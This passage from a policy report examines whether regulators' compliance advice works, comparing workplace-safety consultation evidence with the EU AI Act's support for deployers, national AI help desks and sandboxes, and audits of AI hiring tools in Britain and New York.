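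The researchers found that claims tended to jump around the time of an employer's first visit, which supports the suspicion that firms ask for help after a bad spell. To limit the effect of regression to the mean, they left out the quarter of the first visit and the one before it, and compared the two years before that period with the two years after the visit. They also matched 4,178 visited employers with unvisited ones of similar size, industry and claims history. If a visited employer had an expensive claim during the six months left out, they matched it only with an employer that also had one in that period.

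After the visits, the total number of claims rose slightly compared with the unvisited employers. Claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days stayed about the same or fell, depending on the method, and the cost of claims fell. Each extra visit, up to the fourth, seemed to reduce costs further.

Lower costs with no fall in total claims could mean the advice prevented severe injuries but not minor ones. Employers may also have encouraged workers to report minor injuries, or found lighter duties for injured workers so they could return sooner. Lighter duties would save the firm money without making it safer. The bureau also offers grants for safety equipment, and its consultants help employers apply for them, so some of the benefit may have come from the equipment.

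The matching is better than in most studies of consultation, but it cannot correct for an owner's decision to take safety more seriously. The study also excluded firms with fewer than ten full-time workers. It provides moderate evidence that advisers without regulatory powers can help reduce the cost of injuries, and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries.

### Whether separation itself helps

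The Ohio study did not compare the insurer's advisers with advisers who could also impose penalties. The trials in Ontario and Norway did not test the effect of separating advice from enforcement either. The Ontario trial used advisers from outside the regulator and the Norway trial used inspectors, but they also differed in industry, type of advice and much else.

In American construction, Gray and Mendeloff found far fewer consultations in the 29 states where consultants and inspectors work for different governments than in the other states. If builders were mainly afraid that a consultant would talk to an inspector, they should be more willing to call one in those 29 states. The comparison is rough, because those states also pay a smaller share of the cost of their consultation programmes (15% on average, compared with 32% elsewhere) and have higher penalties. OSHA's confidentiality rules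 apply in both groups, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without them.

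## What AI regulators offer deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to both advise and police organisations that use AI. So far, the advice consists mainly of websites, draft guidelines and a help desk that replies by email. The Act does not require anyone to visit a deployer's workplace, so it has no close equivalent of OSHA's on-site consultations. Deployers' main duties do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether this help improves compliance.

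### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The Act came into force in August 2024 and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two kinds. The first is a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Many medical devices are in this group, so a hospital's tumour-detection software would probably be high-risk. The second is a system with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement.

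The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text of deployers' duties. A hospital that uses AI software to process scans, for example, must follow the provider's instructions and assign someone with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the software. It must also monitor the software's performance and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls which scans go into the software, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's purpose.

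If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people, such as which applicants to interview, must tell those people it is using the system. Public authorities must not use a high-risk system if they find it is missing from the EU's database.

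An official can easily check whether a hospital has kept its logs, but would find it harder to check whether human oversight works. The hospital could name a radiologist as the overseer without giving them enough time to question the software's results, and help desk staff who never visit the hospital would be unlikely to notice.

A deployer can also take on the much heavier duties of a provider. An employer could do this by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving the employer access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer who overlooks that restriction in the contract could have a provider's duties and very little of the information needed to meet them.

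Some rules already apply to deployers. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. A ban on using AI to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

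### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
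| Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Technical standards and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would make compliance unjustifiably expensive. It also told the Commission to have guidance and other support ready by the new dates.

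Some deployers may have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. An employer that buys an applicant-ranking program in 2028 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 if the provider first sold that program in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even without such a change.

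The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to all deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. Previously, they had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. Now they must take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must now help deployers meet this duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

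Deployers will get more written guidance too. The Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extended those guidelines to deployers' duties under Article 26, though without a deadline for that part. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, must prepare a questionnaire for deployers that have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. These deployers will be able to reuse relevant parts of their data-protection assessments.

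Finally, the European Union reduced the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking Article 26 of the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized businesses, and now small mid-caps, it is the lower of the two. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

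### The AI Act Service Desk

The Act makes both member states and the AI Office responsible for advising deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 62* page lists their duties. Member states must organise training and provide channels through which small firms, deployers and, where appropriate, local public authorities can get advice and ask questions. The AI Office must provide templates, run awareness campaigns and maintain a single website with information for everyone the Act covers.

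The European Commission opened the Single Information Platform, a website, in October 2025, together with the AI Act Service Desk. According to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), the desk is a team of experts who work closely with the AI Office. The platform has a searchable copy of the Act and a Compliance Checker, which uses an organisation's answers about its AI system to identify rules that may apply.

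Anyone with an EU Login account can send the desk a question through an online form, in any official EU language. Questions can cover whether a system is high-risk, whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer, and which duties and deadlines apply, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation* by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The desk replies by email. The Commission did not announce a target response time at the launch, but its helpdesk for the Data Act, a separate law on sharing data, aims to reply within 15 working days, according to MLex's *Data Act legal helpdesk for companies set up by EU Commission* (2025).

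The Compliance Checker is faster, but its result depends only on what the user enters. A manager who describes an applicant-ranking program as "office software" may get a reassuring but wrong result. ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) notes that the Commission labelled the platform a beta version. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* (2026) describes the Service Desk's tools as a structured starting point, not a replacement for legal advice.

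The European Commission also turns questions from the public into a list of frequently asked questions, so one deployer's query can help others. Some answers are tentative. The Commission calls its views on AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, "only preliminary at this stage".

Answers can also go out of date. Before the Omnibus, the same list gave August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, so a manager who saved that page would now have the wrong deadline. Specialists can make the same kind of mistake. Mayer Brown's summary of the Omnibus, published six days after the final text, still gave August 2026 as the deadline for regulatory sandboxes.

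Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so an email from the desk is not a definitive statement of the law. Article 62 does not protect a deployer from a fine if the deployer follows advice that turns out to be wrong. A national authority might be lenient with a firm that acted in good faith, but the Act does not require leniency.

It is also unclear who else may see a deployer's question. Article 62 has no rule like OSHA's keeping such questions from enforcement staff, and the Commission did not promise one when it launched the Service Desk. The Omnibus does address a similar problem for very large online platforms, which must comply with both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A hospital that tells the Service Desk that nobody is overseeing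 its software has no comparable assurance.

### Guidelines on high-risk systems

A deployer needs to know whether its system is high-risk before it can work out most of its duties. The Commission had expected to publish guidelines on this question in February 2026 but released a draft in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that a consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

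The draft contains examples for each type of high-risk system, and deployers can download just the part they need. Mayer Brown summarises several examples from recruitment. A program that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person might not be high-risk, but one that decides which qualifications the job requires would be. A program that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, while one that checks a job advertisement for discriminatory wording is not high-risk.

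These examples are more useful to a small employer than the text of the Act, but they leave some difficult cases unresolved. A system can fall outside the category if it only does preparatory work, such as finding relevant documents for a person who then makes the decision, but not if it recommends a particular decision. An assistant that finds the documents and puts the strongest applications first seems to do both.

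The European Commission notes that its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Member states must also take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. A deployer that follows a published example is therefore probably in a stronger position than one that relies on an email.

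### Who enforces deployers' duties

National authorities supervise most deployers, even when the AI Office supervises the company that built their system. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. The AI Office is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. But it supervises a deployer of these systems only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

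Suppose an accounting firm screens job applicants with an assistant that an AI company built on its own model. The AI Office would supervise the AI company, and a national authority would supervise the accounting firm. If the AI company also screened its own applicants with the assistant, the AI Office would supervise that use too. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions that use AI.

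The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate or comply. During an investigation, the company can offer commitments to fix the problem, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. This resembles Denmark's agreements with employers, but the AI Office must publish its decision and name the company, and can fine the company if it breaks a commitment.

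National authorities can also inspect and penalise the deployers they supervise, but each member state sets its own rules on penalties within the limits of the Act. Penalties can include warnings and other measures besides fines. Two hospitals in different countries could therefore face different consequences for the same mistake with the same software.

This split in responsibility has one advantage for a deployer that wants advice: in most cases, the AI Office cannot fine the hospital or accounting firm that contacts the Service Desk. Similarly, in 29 American states, safety consultants work for the state while inspectors work for the federal government. But a cautious manager may not be reassured, because the AI Office also assists national authorities. A national authority could also disagree with the desk's answer.

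The division could also slow the response to a faulty system. If a national authority suspects that a provider the AI Office supervises has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to do so. The hospital must still stop using a system it believes is dangerous, whatever the AI Office decides.

So far, the Commission has put its most visible safety questions to developers. In November 2026, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

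The Omnibus also leaves national authorities some choice about how much advice to give. They "may provide guidance and advice", especially to small firms, and should consult other regulators when a question also falls under laws those regulators enforce. Article 62 requires member states to have a channel for answering queries, but a country could probably meet that requirement with a small office that sends out links to the Commission's website.

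### Regulatory sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox gives firms much closer contact with officials than a help desk does, but it is mainly for providers. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an innovative system before it goes on the market. Officials help identify risks, explain how to meet the Act's requirements and check whether safeguards work. They can suspend the test if the provider cannot reduce a serious risk.

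At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. The provider can use it as evidence of compliance, and other authorities must take it "positively into account". The Commission can see the report only if the provider agrees, and the public can see it only if both the provider and the authority agree.

The Act protects sandbox participants from its administrative fines if they keep to the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection can extend to fines under other laws, such as data-protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on complying with the law. The sandbox therefore offers more than OSHA, which only reduces penalties for employers who follow a consultant's advice.

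Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to other people. If a start-up tests a system for sorting emergency patients and the system wrongly sends someone home, the start-up might avoid a fine, but the patient could still sue. The authority can also still order changes to the system.

A deployer can take part as a provider's partner. For example, a hospital might let a start-up test its system in the emergency department. But the conditions for avoiding a fine mention prospective providers, not deployers, so the hospital would be wise to ask the authority to include protection for it in the plan.

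The same officials who advise the provider also supervise the test, and nothing in Article 57 stops them from sharing what they learn with colleagues who enforce the Act. The protection from fines still gives providers some reason to be open, but it is less useful to a provider that fears a lawsuit or an order to withdraw its system.

Few sandboxes exist so far. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had one running and 16 of the 27 member states had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox took on 12 high-risk systems. The Spanish AI agency used what it had learned to write guidelines for other firms and published them in December 2025. Such guidelines may be the main way sandboxes help deployers, since a hospital that never takes part can still read them.

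*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) focuses on three difficulties: the capacity of authorities, coordination among them, and providers' willingness to take part. Cost should not deter small firms, because they would join free of charge under the Commission's draft rules, while authorities could charge larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. Common EU rules would reduce that risk, but the Commission had not adopted them when Marcelin wrote in April 2026.

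The AI Office can now set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

### National schemes with different designs

Austria and Germany have opened their own national desks. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, runs the *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence*, which is open to the general public as well as to businesses. It covers related subjects such as cybersecurity and AI in the media. Anyone can reuse most of its material freely, so a trade association could adapt a page for dentists or estate agents.

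Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, opened its advice desk in July 2025, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. The German government chose the same agency to lead enforcement of the AI Act, so firms that ask for advice may later be judged by the agency that gave it. Its *AI regulatory sandboxes* page also describes a pilot project in which it simulated a sandbox.

In Britain, a firm with a new AI product may need answers from several regulators, each of which knows only its own rules. To address this, the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services opened the AI and Digital Hub in April 2024 as a one-year pilot. A firm could describe its product once and receive a joint answer if its question concerned at least two of the four regulators. The advice was free and informal, and did not prevent any of them from taking action later. The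 regulators published summaries of their answers so that other firms could learn from them. The pilot closed to new questions in 2025.

Utah negotiates with individual companies. Under a 2024 law, a company can ask the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". It has to show that it has the necessary expertise and money, that its product could substantially benefit consumers, and that it has a plan to monitor and limit the risks. The agreement lasts up to a year and can be extended once. It can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users.

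In January 2026, Utah announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for some long-term conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew prescriptions in that class without them. This gives the state evidence about a system in real use, which it could not get by exchanging emails.

South Korea offers relief to every firm. When its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government opened a support desk for businesses. It also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to limit investigations to exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. The law's duties fall mainly on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Many organisations that only use AI internally therefore have little need for the desk.

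| Scheme | Who can use it | What they receive | Protection from fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Service Desk | Anyone with an EU Login account | An emailed answer | None |
| EU sandboxes | Providers, sometimes with a deployer as partner | Supervised testing and an exit report | No fines under the Act if they follow the plan and guidance |
| German desk | Mainly smaller firms | General information and answers | None |
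| British hub (closed) | Firms with a question for two or more regulators | A joint informal answer | None |
| Utah agreements | Companies that the state accepts | Individual terms for up to a year, renewable once | Reduced fines or time to correct violations |
| South Korean desk | Businesses covered by the law | Advice on the law | No fines for anyone for at least a year |

Utah and the EU sandboxes protect companies only if they cooperate, which gives companies a reason to come forward. South Korea's grace period protects firms whether or not they contact the desk, but it removes one reason to avoid the desk, because a firm that admits to a problem this year is unlikely to be fined for it this year.

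In the simple model of compliance, South Korea's grace period cuts the expected fine to almost zero, so firms will comply only if the other benefits are large enough or if they are preparing for later fines. The same is true of the EU's high-risk duties until December 2027. For now, both governments are in effect relying on advice and the prospect of later fines.

### Use and results

Most published information about these schemes describes what they offer, and no published evaluation appears to have measured whether they improve compliance or reduce harm. Nobody could have measured compliance with the EU's high-risk duties, because those duties do not apply yet. Figures on use and satisfaction could come sooner, but they would be a poor guide to compliance, as they were in the Norwegian trial.

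Evidence from older sandboxes has a similar gap. Marcelin cites studies in which financial-technology sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. These results benefit the firms and their investors, but they do not show that customers lost less money or that the products were safer.

National authorities must publish annual reports on their AI sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, starting a year after each one opens. These reports should help other regulators design sandboxes, but they will cover too few systems to show much about safety. If a quarter of high-risk systems would have a serious failure in their first year, then in a sandbox with 12 systems, like Spain's, three would fail on average. If only one failed, the sandbox might look like a success, but there would be about a 16% chance of seeing one failure or none even if the sandbox had no effect.

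## Which findings carry over to AI deployment

AI regulators have no evaluations of their own advice, so they have to rely on evidence from factories, building sites and hazardous waste. That evidence carries over best to duties a deployer can perform itself, such as telling job applicants that software will score them, and poorly to flaws in the software, which only the provider can correct. The closest direct evidence comes from hiring tools. Many British employers did not realise that their software was making decisions, and New York employers could ignore the city's rules with little risk of a penalty.

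Suppose a delivery company buys a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70. The company doesn't tell applicants about the program, and nobody looks at the rejected applications. Without the company knowing, the program gives low scores to people with gaps in their work history, which puts parents who took time off at a disadvantage.

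An OSHA consultant who finds a saw without a guard has an easier job than an adviser visiting this company about its hiring software, who has only some of the same advantages. The consultant knows that a guard prevents injuries, and the owner can buy one. The guard will probably still be adequate next year, an inspector can see whether it is there, and OSHA can fine the owner if it isn't.

### What employers know

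The most direct recent evidence on deployers' awareness comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily talked to the ICO about how they automate hiring. British law requires extra safeguards when software makes a decision that seriously affects someone without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many of these employers were probably making such decisions.

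Many employers did not think their recruitment software made automated decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* explain that some may have believed it only supported a recruiter's decision when it was making the decision itself. These employers therefore hadn't told applicants about automated decisions or put the required safeguards in place. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, although a few regularly checked the results for bias.

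This is the kind of ignorance that advice can correct. It may be even more common among other employers, since those that volunteer to meet a regulator probably take the rules more seriously than most. But an employer also has a reason to tell its regulator that it misunderstood a rule rather than admit that it ignored one. The ICO did not audit these employers or examine what happened to their applicants.

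The ICO published the report and draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), treats the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. The ICO's report therefore combines information with an implied threat, as the EPA's letters to contractors did.

### What the employer can change

An adviser could help the delivery company with some of its mistakes much more than others.

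| Mistake | Who can correct it | What an adviser could do |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to applicants | The employer | Supply the wording and explain when to send it |
| No human review | The employer, at some cost | Explain what counts as a real review |
| A cut-off score that excludes too many people from one group | The employer, if it has the data | Help it compare rejection rates |
| Low scores for gaps in work history | The provider | Suggest questions for the provider, or advise the employer to stop using the program |

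Notice is the simplest case. The company needs to write a few sentences and send them to every applicant, so a letter or web page might be enough.

Human review takes much more work. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 graduate and apprentice jobs. If the delivery company received as many and a recruiter spent three minutes on each, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. The delivery company bought the program to avoid this work. The ICO also saw tension between efficiency and human involvement, especially when employers were rejecting people.

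Good advice could reduce this burden. Under British law, the company could accept that the program makes the decisions, tell applicants so, and let them ask a person to reconsider. If 2% of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take about ten hours. Many employers the ICO met already had procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could adapt.

A review may still fail to protect applicants if the recruiter simply agrees with the score. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research in which biased recommendations influenced recruiters' decisions. An adviser can recommend hiding the score until the recruiter has read the application, but would have to persuade the company to give up some of the time it had saved.

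### Flaws that only the provider can correct

The delivery company cannot stop the program from penalising gaps in work history. It probably can't discover the problem either, because it sees the scores but not how the program calculates them. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work.

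The provider may not see the whole problem either. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a hiring system often combines parts from several companies. One part extracts information from a CV, another ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off. The combination may be unfair even if each part seems fair on its own. They rely on earlier research and an analysis of three laws, so they show how this can happen but not how often.

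Applicants have started to challenge providers directly. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that an applicant accuses the software company Workday of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. If the allegations are correct, advising the employers one by one would have been a slow way to solve the problem.

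An adviser can still help an employer choose a better product. The ICO (2024) published questions for organisations to ask before they buy a hiring tool. A large employer can refuse to buy until it gets satisfactory answers, but a small one has less bargaining power and may not be able to tell whether an answer is true.

A regulator can also advise the provider. Most providers the ICO studied had trained a single model and supplied it to all their customers, so one correction could improve hiring at many companies. An OSHA inspection, by contrast, seems to help only the company inspected.

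### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO tried this approach between August 2023 and May 2024 by auditing consenting providers of AI hiring tools. Its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical staff. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as sex or race. Some providers had collected information from millions of online profiles, usually without the candidates' knowledge. Others had tried to make recruiters responsible for all legal compliance, often through vague contracts.

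The auditors made 296 recommendations. Providers accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%. On average, they rated the audits 9.3 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the law and 9.0 for helping to reduce privacy risks.

These figures show that providers were willing to listen, which is encouraging, but not that they carried out the recommendations. The ICO later checked some providers with serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had worked towards fixing them. It did not report whether the tools became less biased or whether employers treated applicants more fairly. There was no comparison group, and high ratings are weak evidence here, as they were in the Norwegian trial. The providers had also agreed to the audits, so they may have been unusually cooperative.

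### Whether the adviser knows what works

An adviser who wants to reduce bias must first decide how to measure it. American regulators often use the "four-fifths rule", which compares different groups' success rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women advance to the next stage. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Anything lower is a warning sign, but this rule of thumb cannot settle whether an employer has discriminated.

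Sharma and Molamohammadi note that common measures of fairness can conflict. Unlike someone fitting a guard to a saw, an adviser on AI may therefore have to recommend a change that makes the program fairer by one measure and less fair by another.

Obvious remedies can also fail. The delivery company could ask the provider to hide applicants' sex from the program, but the program might infer it from a women's football team listed under hobbies. To check for bias, some providers estimated applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, but the ICO concluded that these estimates were not accurate enough for that purpose.

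Advisers have a much firmer basis for recommending a notice or a complaints procedure than for recommending a change to the model. Their basis for recommending model changes could improve as regulators see more systems, but for now an adviser who sounds equally confident about both could mislead the company.

### Rules and software that keep changing

Good advice about hiring software can go out of date quickly. Suppose an adviser helps the delivery company test its cut-off of 70 in March and finds no problem. If an update in June lowers scores for one group of applicants, the same cut-off may exclude many more of them. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that providers update these systems continually, but that under the rules a yearly audit is enough, and it is unclear whether a small change requires a new one.

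The rules have also kept changing. The EU has postponed deployers' main duties. In Britain, the ICO initially avoided asking employers about their legal basis for automated hiring because a new law was changing the requirements. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers in California.

One part of the American government may even reject another's advice to employers. The Justice Department has accused the EEOC of breaking civil rights law by issuing guidelines that effectively pressured employers to consider race in hiring, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. Burrows objects that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on "disparate impact", which cover practices that unfairly disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. An employer that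 wants to check its software for bias also has to follow this dispute.

Frequent changes make a leaflet less reliable, but they also give firms more reason to ask for help. This makes it more useful to have an adviser who can return, or a help desk that can tell earlier callers when its answer has changed.

### Violations that outsiders cannot see

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

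For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices directly to applicants. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the delivery company gave the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, it could keep using the program and argue that it needed no audit.

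Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders have no way to check. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because they could count employers that complied but not those that didn't.

A longer search had a similar result. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

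This is a problem for advice as well as enforcement. If the city cannot tell which employers use a covered tool, it doesn't know whom to advise and can't easily tell whether the advice worked. The EPA at least had licence records to help it guess which contractors handled lead paint.

### Whether employers expect a penalty

Breaking Local Law 144 can cost an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. But in June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues said they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

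The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

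An employer with a bad result also had a reason not to publish it. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and posting the result adds a 2% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case. Compliance then costs the employer about $60,000 on average. Even if every penalty were the full $547,500, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed about 11% for compliance to be cheaper. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients knew about the rule, so explaining it again would not have helped.

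The city has since become tougher. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in October 2026 The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that its new commissioner was emphasising enforcement of existing laws on AI. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division. Both WilmerHale and DLA Piper, which sell legal advice, tell employers to list their automated hiring tools. If employers take this advice because they now fear a penalty, enforcement will have increased the demand for advice.

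### Rules that mainly require documents

Even full compliance with Local Law 144 might not make hiring much fairer, because the law sets no limit on bias. An employer whose program selects women half as often as men can comply by publishing that fact, although it might still be breaking other discrimination laws. The law relies on applicants to avoid unfair employers, but the students often failed to find the documents in 30 minutes, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide what to do.

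An audit can also miss discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that passed bias audits but still discriminated by race and role. Averaging is one way an audit can miss this. Suppose the delivery company has 100 Black and 100 white applicants for driving jobs, and the same numbers for office jobs.

| Job | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
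|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

New York allows auditors to combine data from different jobs, and even from different employers that use the same tool. The combined figures look fair, but Black applicants for office jobs advance half as often as white applicants.

Missing information causes a similar problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.72. Among published audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if the worst case were assumed for each group. Under a milder assumption,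 the figure was 28%.

The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real results, and some auditors used only invented applicants with random scores. Such an audit doesn't measure how the program treats actual people.

Advice that helps an employer produce these documents could therefore improve measured compliance without changing who gets hired. The Norwegian home-care inspections showed a similar pattern. The documents can still be useful, though. More than half of the New York audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which gave those employers a reason to investigate. In Britain, providers that tested their tools for bias could generally show the ICO that they had changed the tools when they found a problem.

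### Whether advice matters more or less for AI

Advice may matter more for AI than for workplace safety because the rules are new. A factory owner has had decades to learn that saws need guards, and has probably met an inspector or knows another owner who has. An employer that bought its first hiring software last year may not know that the law treats a low score as a decision. The ICO's findings strongly support this argument for advice, at least on basic questions such as whether a rule applies and what to tell applicants.

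Compliance assistance may work less well for AI because regulators are new to it too. A workplace safety consultant can draw on decades of accident records. New York's officials missed most of the possible problems in the 32 audits they reviewed, so their advice to employers might not have been much better. Employers also have less reason to ask for help if nobody is enforcing the rules.

Each argument is right about part of the job. One visit could probably get the delivery company to give applicants a notice and a way to contest rejections. Advice is less likely to help the parents with gaps in their work history, unless the adviser can recognise the problem and someone can get the provider to fix it. An AI regulator that advises only deployers will leave many such flaws in place, however good its advice is.

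## How an AI regulator could test its advice

An AI regulator could invite a random half of deployers to use its advisory service, then audit a random sample of each half a year later. If every invited deployer used the service, about 860 audits per group would be enough to detect a fall in violations from 30% to 24%. If the invitation led only one in five to use it, the regulator would need more than 20,000 audits per group, so smaller countries would have to use another design.

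### What to measure

The best main outcome to measure is probably violations found in random audits. Officials usually inspect firms they suspect, which is why Stafford had to correct for how they chose firms. If auditors choose deployers at random and don't know which ones received advice, they can fairly compare those that did with those that didn't. They should check what deployers do as well as what they have written down. At the delivery company, an auditor could pick 20 recent rejections and check that each applicant had received a notice, and that someone who could change the result had read any appeal.

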